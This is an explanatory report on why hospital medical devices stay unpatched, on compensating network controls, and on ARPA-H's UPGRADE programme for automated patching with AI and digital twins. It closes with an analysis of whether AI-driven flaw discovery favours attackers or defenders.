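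An FBI notice made the 53% figure well known in 2022. As quoted in First Health's *Centralized Patch Management*, the FBI reported that 53% of medical devices and other internet-connected products in hospitals had known critical flaws. The FBI seems to have taken the figure from Cynerio, which sells device security to hospitals. The figure includes products that never touch a patient, and a critical flaw is not necessarily one that attackers use. Siemens drops the restriction to connected products when it writes that 53% of "all hospital equipment" has critical flaws.

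Siemens gives no source for the 96%. As the share of hospitals with at least one vulnerable device, it is also a weak measure of security. If 8% of devices had such a flaw, spread at random, a hospital with 40 devices would have a 96% chance of owning at least one flawed device. Most hospitals have far more than 40, so the figure could be near 100% even if security were quite good.

### Why a scanner outlives its operating system

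Microsoft supported Windows 10 for about ten years, but much of that time passes before a hospital buys a device that runs it. Suppose a maker starts designing a blood analyser around the ordinary edition in 2016 and begins selling it in 2019. A hospital buys one in 2021 and keeps it for 12 years. Microsoft supports the software for the first four years, and the hospital uses the analyser without that support for the other eight.

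The analyser may still give accurate results in 2033, so doctors have no medical reason to replace it. Respondents to RunSafe's survey gave several reasons for keeping devices past end of support: no acceptable replacement (38%), budget (36%), regulatory or approval constraints (34%) and no upgrade from the vendor (24%). A maker with a newer model to sell also has little reason to move the old one to a newer version of Windows.

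A device can stay in use after a hospital replaces it. Wilkerson said many legacy devices are resold to healthcare organisations that can't afford newer ones. A wealthier hospital can therefore improve its own security by replacing old devices while a poorer one takes on the risk.

### Why installation is slow even when a patch exists

Large companies also have hundreds of thousands of computers to patch, but they can settle on a few operating systems and keep them at similar versions, while a hospital buys equipment from too many vendors to do this. Andrew Carney, who by 2024 was also managing ARPA-H's work on hospital patching, made this comparison in an interview with Healthcare Dive. He added that scheduling downtime in a hospital is "contentious" even without a security problem. An emergency department needs its monitors even at night, when an office could update its computers.

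Someone may also have to walk to each device to update it. Suppose a hospital has 400 bedside monitors of the same model, and each takes half an hour to update, including the wait for the bed to be free. Updating all of them once would take 200 hours. Doing so four times a year would take 800 hours, and doing so monthly would take 2,400, which is more than one person's full-time job.

Staff have good reason to fear that a patch will break something. Christian Espinosa, who runs a medical device security company, writes that he has seen routine patches disable critical equipment for days. A vendor tests its patch on its own product, but an expert interviewed in Healthcare Brew's *A pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024) pointed out that this doesn't show how the patch will work with a hospital's other equipment. The hospital finds out when it installs the patch,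 unless it has a spare device to test on.

Hospitals are often right to wait for the manufacturer before patching a device. ECRI, a non-profit organisation that evaluates medical technology, advises hospitals not to patch medical devices without specific guidance from the manufacturer. ECRI's *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020) extends this advice to control workstations, such as the computers on which radiologists view scans. These often look like ordinary Windows computers, so a hospital that applied its normal update policy to everything running Windows could patch a medical device by accident. Many old devices also can't check whether a patch is genuine, according to *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025), so someone has to confirm that the file came from the manufacturer before installing it.

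*Patching Up* (Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of how this works in practice. The researchers interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three device makers, and collected data on how 25 devices got their updates. Patching was laborious and costly for both the healthcare organisations and the device makers. The researchers doubt that conventional patching can work in healthcare without overwhelming it "operationally and financially". The sample is small, but the conclusion is hard to dismiss because it draws on interviews with both the people who make the updates and the people who install them.

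### More patches every month

Those interviews took place before the surge in flaws found by AI. Health-ISAC's *Vulnerability Metrics and Reporting* (2024) lists 29,066 new CVEs in 2023. The 2026 count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume.

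A large number of flaws adds little work on office computers, because Microsoft puts its Windows fixes into one monthly package. Each computer needs one installation and usually one restart, whether the package contains 80 fixes or 800. The number of flaws affects the hospital's work mostly when it has to install each product's updates separately.

Device makers have more to do, because they must check that each package works with their equipment. A larger package changes more of Windows, so it is more likely to break something, and the cause is harder to find. If attackers start using just one of the flaws, the maker may have to test the whole package quickly to get that flaw fixed.

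Machines past end of support are even worse off. New versions of Windows contain a lot of old code, so a Windows 11 patch can reveal to attackers a flaw in an old machine that will never get a fix. When defenders find and patch more flaws in supported versions, they can therefore put these machines at greater risk.

Medical device makers are also disclosing more flaws. Medcrypt, which sells security products to them, reports that US government advisories about medical devices have become 386% more frequent since 2016. Medcrypt's *What the Medical Device Industry Can Learn From Past Cybersecurity Vulnerability Disclosures* (2025) also found that mentions of patches in these advisories fell by 22% in 2024. When an advisory comes without a patch, the hospital has to protect the device by other means.

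### Protecting a machine that nobody can patch

Hospitals have several compensating controls to choose from.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the machine | Attacks over the network | Staff carry results by hand and lose remote monitoring | Someone reconnects it, or it has a wireless link nobody knew about |
| Segmentation: a separate part of the network that few machines can reach | Worms and intruders spreading from office computers | Equipment, and time to learn which connections each device needs | The attacker controls a machine that is allowed to connect |
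| Blocking unneeded traffic at the hospital's firewall | Many attacks from outside | Staff time to keep the rules up to date | The attack starts inside |
| Watching the device's traffic | Nothing by itself, but staff can step in | Software, and people to answer alarms at any hour | The attack moves faster than the staff, or false alarms bury it |
| Runtime protection: software on the device that blocks common ways of exploiting it | Many attacks on memory errors, including unknown ones | A licence, and usually the maker's cooperation | The attacker uses a stolen password or a logic flaw |
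| Stricter logins | Stolen passwords and misuse of unattended computers | Delays in reaching patient records | Busy staff find ways around them |

WannaCry is the best evidence that firewalls and network isolation can protect unpatched machines. Both official reviews concluded that properly managed firewalls would have protected NHS organisations whether or not they had installed the patch. Trusts could also have protected scanners running Windows XP by isolating them from the rest of the network.

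The attack also showed how disruptive isolation can be when nobody has prepared for it. It disrupted more uninfected trusts (46) than infected ones (34). Some of the uninfected trusts had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because they had no timely advice, and their staff went back to pen and paper. Others had lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. Planned segmentation causes less disruption because the hospital has already identified the connections patients depend on and can leave them open.

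Healthcare IT staff who spoke to Healthcare Brew thought segmentation and attack rehearsals were as important as patching. But segmentation costs money up front. After WannaCry, inspectors carried out 190 assessments of NHS trusts and found that most needed capital investment in areas such as firewalls, segmentation and replacement devices.

The simplest rule is to keep medical systems off the public internet, but some hospitals and clinics break it. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) found that a large share of the healthcare services it could reach online had security flaws and that many connections were unencrypted. It recommends never connecting medical systems to the internet. One exception is FHIR, a standard designed for exchanging patient data between organisations over the internet. A FHIR server has to be reachable to exchange data, so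 the hospital can't isolate it and has to patch it quickly.

*Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) repeatedly scanned the internet for servers that store and send medical images. About half of the servers found in the first scan were gone by the second, but the study attributes this mostly to temporary set-ups and changing addresses, not to hospitals taking them offline for safety. Among the servers that stayed, 87 showed signs of a software update, most often after a flaw was announced in a widely used imaging toolkit. One of the five addresses the study identified as belonging to hospitals was still reachable in the third scan and was running a severely vulnerable version of that toolkit.

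Strict login rules are harder to enforce in a hospital than in a bank. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium explained that ward computers stay logged in for a whole shift because a delay could hurt a patient. Hospitals also let doctors open a record in an emergency and check afterwards whether they should have, he said. He thinks hospital security measures have to fit the way people work, because staff get around the ones that don't. This is a practical reason to protect the network around a device, since nurses never notice that protection.

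Runtime protection needs no effort from nurses either, and 82% of respondents to RunSafe's survey said they had widely deployed it or were trying it out. But RunSafe sells such protection, and "trying it out" could mean on a single device.

Hospitals don't always put good controls in place. *Medical Device Defence* draws on Allani's four years as an infrastructure lead in hospital systems. He writes that when staff couldn't patch a device, they filed an exception to the patching policy and left the device on the network without segmentation or follow-up, and the exception became permanent. When hospitals asked manufacturers about known flaws, the most common outcome was no reply. This is one person's experience, and other hospitals may do better. An expiry date on each exception would at least make staff review the device, and ARPA-H is funding tools that could isolate such devices automatically.

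## ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme: an attempt to automate patching inside hospitals

WannaCry infected hospitals two months after the patch came out, because installing patches was the slow step. ARPA-H is now paying for tools to speed it up through UPGRADE (Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense), a programme of more than $50 million announced in May 2024. The goal was to safely deploy a fix within "a matter of days" of detecting a flaw in a device. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a hospital using an UPGRADE tool on equipment in patient care, and nobody outside the programme seems to have published a test of one.

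UPGRADE's target is more ambitious than a comparison with the 491-day average that ARPA-H has quoted would suggest. That average is counted from when a patch is available. UPGRADE's few days are counted from when someone detects the flaw, so they also have to cover writing and testing the fix.

In the earlier example with faster AI tools, reducing the time a hospital takes to install patches from 90 days to five would reduce its exposure from 89 days to four.

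ARPA-H (2024) planned UPGRADE as a three-year programme in two phases. It told applicants to assume a March 2025 start but did not announce the teams until November 20, 2025. Three years from then would be late 2028, shortly after Microsoft's last paid updates for ordinary Windows 10 end. Whether a team continues to the second phase depends on its results in the first, and ARPA-H does not seem to have announced yet which teams will continue.

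### How the four parts fit together

ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, the programme's main page, divides the work into four technical areas.

| Part | Its job | Delay it should shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability mitigation platform | Plans fixes for a hospital's equipment and helps staff deploy them | Deciding what to patch, and installing it |
| Digital twins | Software copies of devices on which staff can try out fixes | Testing, and waiting for a free device to test on |
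| Automated detection | Finds flaws in the devices | Finding and confirming flaws |
| Automated remedies | Produces patches or other defences | Waiting for the maker |

Suppose an infusion pump has a flaw. A detection tool finds it by examining the pump's *digital twin*, a software copy that should behave like the real pump. A remedy tool then writes a patch, or a rule that blocks the dangerous network traffic. The platform tests the remedy on the twin, alongside twins of the equipment it communicates with, and shows hospital staff the results. If they approve, the platform helps them deploy the remedy on the real pumps.

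Andrew Carney, who manages the programme, called the twin a "gym" in an interview with Healthcare Brew, because a hospital can test many changes there without touching a patient's equipment. He said at a conference covered in GovCIO Media & Research's *New ARPA-H Director Outlines Cybersecurity, Innovation Agenda* that hospitals could also use it to test other companies' security products, including AI agents.

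The other parts depend heavily on the twins. According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers*, the detection and remedy teams study the copies that the twin-builders make. If a copy leaves out part of a pump's software, the detection tool can't find a flaw there, and nobody will notice if a patch breaks that part.

ARPA-H wants UPGRADE's tools to use makers' patches and recommended settings first, and to look for other remedies only for the risk that remains. This is sensible because even a tool that only found the right patch and arranged its installation would help.

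### What the teams are building

ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists ten teams and an initial commitment of up to $43 million. Four of the teams have published budgets that total $44.9 million, so some of the money must depend on later decisions.

**When to patch.** Siemens Healthineers (2026), which makes scanners and laboratory equipment, has $6.9 million for the first phase of its project, SHIELD. It plans to use a large set of medical records to simulate patients and staff moving through a hospital, especially the imaging and laboratory departments. The simulation should show which machines to patch first, when an update would disrupt care least, and which other staff, equipment or appointment times the hospital could use in the meantime. For example, it might compare taking a CT scanner offline on a Sunday morning with doing so on a Tuesday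 night, based on how many emergency scans the hospital usually does at those times.

This addresses the scheduling delay but doesn't help a scanner that has no patch. Siemens announced the contract in June 2026 and has described plans but no results.

Three university teams want to reduce the fear that a patch will break something. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026) describes ARMOR-H, which has up to $7 million in funding. ARMOR-H will test patches in an emulated hospital before they are installed and estimate how each would affect patient care.

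Building twins by hand is slow, so the Vanderbilt team plans to have language models build them from user manuals and public source code. Three device makers are helping to check the results. But those makers chose to take part, and a good copy of one of their devices would be little evidence that the models can copy an old scanner whose maker won't cooperate.

Northeastern University leads PATCH, the largest project with a published budget, at up to $19 million. Kevin Fu, who previously worked on device security at the FDA, runs it. In its first 12 months, the team plans to emulate at least 1,500 pieces of hospital equipment, including pumps, monitors and scanners. A large hospital may own tens of thousands of devices, but many are identical, so the number of different models matters more, and Northeastern hasn't published it.

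Fu's group also wants to change how hospitals judge their security. A hospital could simulate an attack to see how much of its care would continue. Archimedes Center's *The PATCH of Asclepius* compares this to crash-testing a car, which reveals more than checking that it has seatbelts.

The third university project, described in Georgia Tech's *What if Hospitals Could Automatically Protect Patients from Cyber Threats?*, has up to $12 million for a similar whole-hospital simulation. Its team includes Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The researchers interviewed IT staff at two Georgia hospital systems before development began in January 2026. None of the three universities has reported how well its digital twins work.

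Trail of Bits, which finished second in DARPA's contest, is building an AI system that produces and checks several remedies for each flaw in a medical device. The project addresses the delay while hospitals wait for the manufacturer's patch. Several remedies could help because one hospital might be able to update a pump while another could only block some of its traffic, but staff would also have more options to evaluate. Little is public about the project beyond ARPA-H's one-sentence description.

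Aarno Labs, whose CodeHawk tool analysed the Contec monitor's firmware, leads another team. The team wants to generate patches automatically and prove mathematically that they work. The Contec repair is the closest this part of UPGRADE has to a track record, but it came from an earlier project.

Galois, a research company, aims to protect machines that nobody can patch, and to do so without changing the machines themselves. Galois' *UPGRADE* describes software called 5STARS that monitors a hospital's network and models how its devices normally communicate. Before staff make a change, the software checks it against the model. For example, if a pump receives its list of drug limits from a server every night, the check should flag a firewall rule that would block the transfer.

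The model can include only what happened while the software was monitoring, so it might omit a backup system that the hospital uses in emergencies or a connection that an engineer uses once a year. Hospital staff would have to add such cases, or the software might treat an essential connection as unnecessary.

For devices that can't be patched, Galois and its partner Kry10 have developed a small piece of hardware called Mitigation Guard. Staff plug it between the device and the rest of the network, and it blocks malicious traffic and access to faulty features. This is a form of segmentation, but it can be much more precise than moving a whole group of devices to a separate network.

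Galois also uses AI to search manuals, manufacturers' websites and government databases for information about each device, and to turn that information into instructions for staff. The search covers products whose manufacturer has been bought by another company. It could have helped hospitals that owned the Epsimed MN-120, a relabelled Contec monitor, because they had to know to ask Contec for the patch.

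### The two hackathons

The only public result comes from a hackathon that the ten teams had held by March 2026. There they worked on connecting their tools and on problems modelled on real hospitals. Galois called the hackathon a success but gave no scores.

The organisers held a second event in Nashville by June. For each problem, they put a vulnerable device on a simulated network modelled on a small rural, mid-sized or large urban hospital. The flaws were real and already public, and affected software that assigns network addresses, transfers files, processes medical images or passes data between records systems. Galois reported that its team had defended against eight of the nine flaws.

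This is encouraging, because the flaws were in quite different kinds of software and Galois' approach doesn't need the device maker to do anything. But nine problems are too few to estimate a success rate. A system that works 70% of the time would solve at least eight of nine problems about one time in five. Galois also didn't report how long the defences took to set up. Nor did it report whether every device could still do its normal work, which matters because a defence that blocks an attack by cutting off a patient monitor's readings may not be an improvement.

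The flaws were also known in advance, so the score doesn't measure the ability to find new ones. The other nine teams' scores don't seem to be public.

### Why firmware is harder than contest code

The systems in DARPA's contest worked from source code. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes a similar starting point for automated repair in general. The system gets the program, evidence of the flaw (such as a crashing input) and often some tests, then changes the source code.

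An outside team working on a medical device often has only the firmware. Today's Medical Developments explains that engineers normally fix a mistake by changing the source code and recompiling it, which a team without the source code can't do.

A decompiler can turn firmware back into something that looks like source code, but much of the structure is guesswork and the programmers' comments are lost. A line that compared a dose with the maximum dose may come back as a comparison between two numbered memory locations. An AI model then has to work out what the values in those locations represent before it can tell whether the comparison is wrong.

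The repair also has to fit back into the original program, whose other parts rely on data being in particular places. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of a tool for this job, describes a flaw that was easy to fix in the decompiled code. Recompiling that code would have corrupted part of the program's memory if the tool hadn't preserved the original layout.

Someone then has to run the repaired firmware to test it. Device firmware often runs without an ordinary operating system and exchanges signals with sensors, motors and other hardware. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* (2025) says existing emulators need a lot of manual work to imitate this hardware. For example, a pump's software might wait at startup for a signal that its door is closed. If the emulator doesn't send it, the software never reaches the code that needs testing.

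### How well automatic firmware repair works

The clearest published success rates come from *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025), which describes a tool that carries existing fixes into old firmware for cheap internet-connected devices without the maker's help. Of the flaws it targeted, the tool fixed 76% in a standard set of test programs and 96% in 30 real firmware images. The paper presents the tool as a technique for rewriting small parts of compiled programs, not as AI.

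Hospitals could in principle use such a tool to add an upstream patch to a bedside monitor's firmware without waiting for the monitor's maker. But the 30 images all ran Linux, and many medical devices don't. A successful repair in this study also doesn't show that a patched medical device would still treat patients correctly.

There is less evidence on language models. *SCRIBE* tested 18 people and three leading models on repairing decompiled code. All of them received the correct fix for the original source code and a test to check their work. They had to transfer a known repair to the compiled program, which is much easier than finding the flaw and devising a fix. The task is realistic when an upstream patch exists, but outsiders have no fix to copy when the flaw is in the device maker's own code. There seem to be no published success rates for AI models repairing medical device firmware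 in that situation.

### Does a digital twin behave enough like the device?

ARPA-H has told the teams that their digital twins don't have to reproduce a device's physical behaviour, because the programme is about software flaws. The twins also don't have to cover every device in a hospital. These limits are reasonable for a three-year project, but they affect what a test on a twin can prove.

A twin that runs a pump's real firmware could show that a patch stops an attack, that the pump still starts and communicates with the server, and that the software calculates the right dose, but not that the motor delivers that dose. If a patch slows the software slightly, signals might reach the motor late, and the effect might not show up in a twin without a realistic motor. Some of the twins may include simulated patients, which would catch more of these problems.

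Another weakness of twins that language models build from manuals is that they could be poor at finding flaws unless they also run the device's real software. A manual describes what the device should do, while a flaw usually lies in something its designers didn't intend. Such a twin could still be good for checking whether a patch disrupts normal work.

Researchers outside UPGRADE face the same limits. In *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis*, Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated hospital with a records system and building controls, and trained an AI agent to defend it against password guessing by tightening its firewall. They don't claim that it mirrors a working hospital, and they leave connecting it to physical devices for later.

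A team could test a digital twin by giving it and the real device the same inputs, before and after a patch, and counting how often their responses differ. A hospital could then judge how much to trust the twin. No UPGRADE team seems to have published this comparison.

### Who signs off a fix the maker did not write

People are supposed to approve the fixes, even though the programme's name includes the word "autonomous". Carney told Healthcare Brew that "people will be the deciders", and Vanderbilt University plans a dashboard where staff give final approval. Rawat and colleagues also argue for human approval, because a tool that isolates a machine to stop an attack could interrupt treatment.

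That is hard to reconcile with ARPA-H's *Module Announcement; Universal PatchinG and Remediation for Autonomous DEfense (UPGRADE)* (2024), which promised protection without extra staff or manual effort. If the platform proposed 40 remedies a week and each took half an hour to review carefully, the reviews would take 20 hours, half of one person's working week. The hospital might save more time than that elsewhere, but a small hospital may not have anyone qualified to do the reviews.

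Whoever approves a patch also takes on legal responsibility for it. Good test results from a digital twin would be useful evidence that a hospital's own patch was safe, but the FDA doesn't seem to have said whether it would accept them.

The FDA does not require a slow and expensive approval process for most patches that only strengthen security, although Galois tells hospitals that every medical device update needs one. Galois's better argument for leaving devices alone is that a hospital's own patch may be incompatible with the maker's next update. That update might fail, or it might overwrite the hospital's patch and bring the flaw back without anyone noticing.

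The simplest answer is for the device's maker to check and release the patch. The outside team working on the Contec monitor shared its patch with the company in the hope that it would do so. ARPA-H asked applicants for letters of support from device makers, and says the teams building twins may need their permission. But the devices that most need an outside patch are often those whose makers have gone out of business or would rather sell a newer model.

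Network isolation largely avoids this problem because the hospital controls its own network. Galois' approach is therefore the part of UPGRADE most likely to reach hospitals early, though it leaves the flaw in the device.

### Can small hospitals run it?

ARPA-H wants the tools to work everywhere from major medical centres to remote rural hospitals. Northeastern's partners include the Michigan Center for Rural Health, and Siemens says it is working with hospitals, including poorly funded rural ones. The second hackathon used a small rural network for some of its problems. ARPA-H also encourages open-source software, which would save hospitals the cost of a licence.

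The software is only part of the cost, however. Siemens plans to run its simulation at more than a quintillion operations per second, which takes a supercomputer. A rural hospital would need Siemens or someone else to run the simulation for it. Each hospital would also have to keep its twin up to date, since tests on an outdated twin could miss newly added devices.

Some of the work remains physical too. If a hospital had 60 old devices in different rooms and each needed its own Mitigation Guard, someone would have to install 60 guards, replace any that failed and make sure nobody unplugged them. The hardware seems to have no public price.

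On October 26, 2026, the White House's cyber office and the health department launched Project Lifeline 250, a pilot programme separate from UPGRADE that offers rural hospitals free security help (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). Such help could give a small hospital someone to run UPGRADE's tools once they are ready, but there is no public sign yet of a plan to combine the two programmes.

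## Does defence gain as much from AI as attack does?

Whether a hospital gains as much from AI as its attackers do depends mostly on what happens once a fix exists. UPGRADE is meant to speed up patch installation, the step AI has changed least so far.

### Where each case slowed down

| Case | Who controlled the code | Finding | Fixing | Installing | What held things up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
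| DARPA's contest | The organisers, on test copies | At most 12 hours per task | 45 minutes on average | Not part of the contest | Checking that patches were correct |
| The criminal zero-day of May 2026 | The tool's vendor | Not published | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Anthropic's reports | Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers | Faster than people could check the findings | 12% of reported flaws patched by November | Not counted | People to check reports and design fixes |
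| OpenEMR | The project's maintainers | About 4 weeks to the first reports | About 4 weeks for most, up to 11 for the rest | Not counted | Unknown, probably clinics' own updates |
| Contec monitor | Contec | Not published | 235 days from the first trial fix to a released patch | Not counted | The maker |
| WannaCry | Microsoft, and vendors for the scanners | Before the patch of March 2017 | Finished 59 days before the attack | Not done in 59 days on most infected machines | Installation |
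| UPGRADE | Mostly device makers | Goal: days for all three steps | | | No public results from patient care |

In the cases where patching was quick, whoever wrote the fix could also put it into the product. Mozilla could add 271 fixes to one version of Firefox because it controls the code, and BeyondTrust updated its cloud customers' systems without waiting for them to act. OpenEMR's maintainers released fixes quickly, but each clinic with its own server then had to install them.

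In the slow cases, work usually passed from one organisation to another, each with its own backlog and reasons to wait. But controlling the code isn't enough by itself. Contec owned its firmware, yet both of its trial fixes still contained the hidden function.

WannaCry also shows that patches are installed slowly partly because of staffing and priorities. Within days of the attack, engineers had patched most of the doctors' practices that it infected.

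The "Installing" column is mostly empty because hardly anyone publishes that figure. It is the one a hospital's patients depend on.

### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, a device maker learns privately of a flaw, takes 30 days to write a fix and another 90 to test it. Hospitals then take 491 days to install it. Attackers learn of the flaw from the published patch and need three days to build an exploit. The 491 days is an average that ARPA-H has quoted without a public source. On its UPGRADE page, ARPA-H says more cautiously that health technology "can take over a year to patch at scale". The three days is about the speed Rapid7 found for serious flaws.

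| | No AI | AI writes the fix | AI writes the fix, and hospitals install it in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30 days | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Maker's testing | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Installation | 491 days | 491 days | 14 days |
| Total | 611 days | 581 days | 104 days |
| Total time saved | – | 5% | 83% |
| Attackers have an exploit | Day 123 | Day 93 | Day 93 |
| Exposure window | 488 days | 488 days | 11 days |
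| Window if attackers already had the flaw on day 0 | 611 days | 581 days | 104 days |

Writing the fix in 45 minutes shortens the total time by about 5% but does not shorten the exposure window, because attackers also start 30 days sooner. Installing the fix faster cuts the window by 98%.

The 491 days may be too high, but the result doesn't depend on it. If hospitals took 90 days to install the patch, writing it faster would save 14% of the total time, and the window would be 87 days whether or not the patch was written faster.

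The bottom row covers a flaw that attackers are already using when the maker hears of it, so writing the patch faster does shorten the window. This may be common among the flaws attackers care about. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) cites Mandiant figures in which the first known attack came 63 days after the patch in 2018–19 and seven days before it in 2025. VulnCheck's data don't show such a steady trend.

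Once hospitals install patches in 14 days, the maker's testing takes up 90 of the remaining 104 days. At that point AI can't shorten patch writing any further, and tools that speed up testing, such as UPGRADE's digital twins, would matter much more.

### A system that updates itself, and a device that never gets a patch

Now suppose the flaw is in a records system that the vendor runs on its own servers. The vendor tests a fix for seven days, installs it for every customer within a day of publishing it, and faces the same attackers. The attackers need three days, so they have no window in which to exploit the flaw, whoever wrote the fix.

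AI-written patches help most when customers already get their updates quickly. If attackers already knew of the flaw, a fix that took 30 days to write would leave these customers exposed for 38 days, while one that took 45 minutes would leave them exposed for eight. The faster fix cuts exposure by 79%, compared with 5% for the device that hospitals update themselves.

Automatic updates carry their own risk because a bad one reaches everybody at once. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. A vendor that sends AI-written fixes straight to hundreds of hospitals needs a way to test them at a few hospitals first and to undo them if they cause problems.

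At the other extreme is a device that never receives a patch. Suppose it contains a shared library whose maintainers take 30 days to release a fix, but the device's maker has gone out of business. Attackers have an exploit three days after the fix, on day 33, and the hospital replaces the device after five years, so the device is exposed for 1,792 days. If AI lets the maintainers release the fix 30 days sooner, attackers also have their exploit 30 days sooner, and the exposure grows slightly, to 1,822 days. Isolating the device within 14 days of the fix's release would cut the exposure to at most 11 days, provided that the isolation held.

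### What happens when both sides find more flaws

The usual theoretical starting point is *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which models what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. AI lets both sides do roughly that when they search for flaws.

In their model, a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, and what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. The defender fixes everything it finds. On average, the attacker is left with this many zero-days:

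*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If an attacker and a defender each find 10, they will rarely find the same ones, and the attacker is left with nine that the defender hasn't found. If each finds 50, the attacker is left with 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is left with nine, and if both find all 100, none are left. Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and then it helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive.

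In a hospital, finding a flaw doesn't mean it has been fixed, but the favourable result for defenders depends on assuming that it does. The last column of this table shows the result if the hospital has installed fixes for only half the flaws defenders have found, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if every found flaw gets fixed | Usable by the attacker if the hospital has installed half the fixes |
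|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

The balance shifts in the defender's favour only if the hospital installs more than half of the fixes, and the more it installs, the sooner the shift comes. Even this result is optimistic for the hospital, because it assumes that attackers learn nothing from the published patches.

When Garfinkel and Dafoe relax some of their assumptions, they find that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. They thought automated tools might make this overlap more likely, and Anthropic gave the same overlap as its reason for shortening its disclosure deadlines. This is encouraging for software makers, who can fix flaws that attackers are about to find, but the shorter deadlines make things harder for hospitals that are slow to patch.

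Garfinkel and Dafoe recount an opposing argument that Eric Rescorla made in 2005. He claimed that defenders who search for flaws do little to disarm attackers, who are unlikely to have found the same ones. If he is right, many published patches alert attackers to flaws they would otherwise have missed.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object to applying this kind of theory to most organisations. The theory assumes that defenders notice a growing threat and spend more in time to meet it. Murphy and Stone call organisations that don't do this "trailing-edge organizations". These run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

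*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the same worry by treating flaws as a queue. In the model, successful exploits rise disproportionately when AI speeds up attackers fourfold but doesn't speed up defenders. The rates are illustrative, so the model can't be used to estimate how bad this would be for a real hospital.

### The case for defence

AI could help hospitals most by removing flaws before products ship, which would leave attackers no patch to study. Murphy and Stone, though otherwise pessimistic, expect this to shift the balance significantly towards defence in the long run, because makers decide what code they release and can have AI review all of it. OpenEMR's maintainers already use AI to review new code.

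AI's benefits to defence will take a long time to reach hospital equipment. Murphy and Stone point out that most of the code in use is not new, and they thought in 2025 that AI was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Models have improved since then, but a hospital may keep a scanner for 12 years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects AI to make the digital world larger and more complex, so defenders may also have more code to check.

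Defenders also benefit because one fix can serve every user of a product. This partly answers a concern in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, that the best AI models are becoming too expensive for defenders to run on everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on AI to scan a large body of code and find little of value. A rural hospital couldn't afford that for each product it owns, but the maker of a pump used in 1,000 hospitals could pay $75,000 once, which comes to $75 per hospital.

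A fix still has to reach the systems that need it. Murphy and Stone give the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, and people who ran ordinary web servers installed it quickly. Owners of industrial equipment and other products that contained OpenSSL had to wait weeks for the makers to pass it on, and those whose maker had closed down never got it.

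A third hope is that defenders will have the strongest models before attackers do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls for "differential access", under which AI companies would limit who can use their most dangerous tools and help defenders use them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing took a similar approach a year later.

Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on that 2025 proposal, now warn that early access gives defenders only a temporary lead. They estimate from past trends that models anyone can download are about eight months behind the best ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, that lead would end in December. Eight months is about 240 days, long enough for the 104-day process in the worked example but not for the 611-day one. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by US scientific advisers, also says that limits on access are unlikely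 to last, because powerful models spread in too many ways.

Finally, the stock of old flaws may shrink. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect defence to win "eventually, probably", above all in phones, browsers and big internet services, which are easy to patch. They think a few years of constant attacks may come first. There is no good evidence yet that the stock is shrinking. Anthropic's models keep finding more candidate flaws, but perhaps only because better models search more thoroughly.

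A hospital runs down its stock of vulnerabilities by installing patches. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, expects a forced correction of years of neglected technical problems. Software makers will fix each product once, after which their customers will have to install the fix on every machine that runs it.

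AI can also help defenders in ways that don't involve patches, such as reading network traffic to list every machine and the software on it. Murphy and Stone think this might have prevented the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit agency, in which attackers stole the records of about 148 million people. Equifax staff patched the flaw within days on the systems they knew about, but they missed an old web application, and attackers got in through it two months later. A hospital that has forgotten about a relabelled monitor faces much the same risk.

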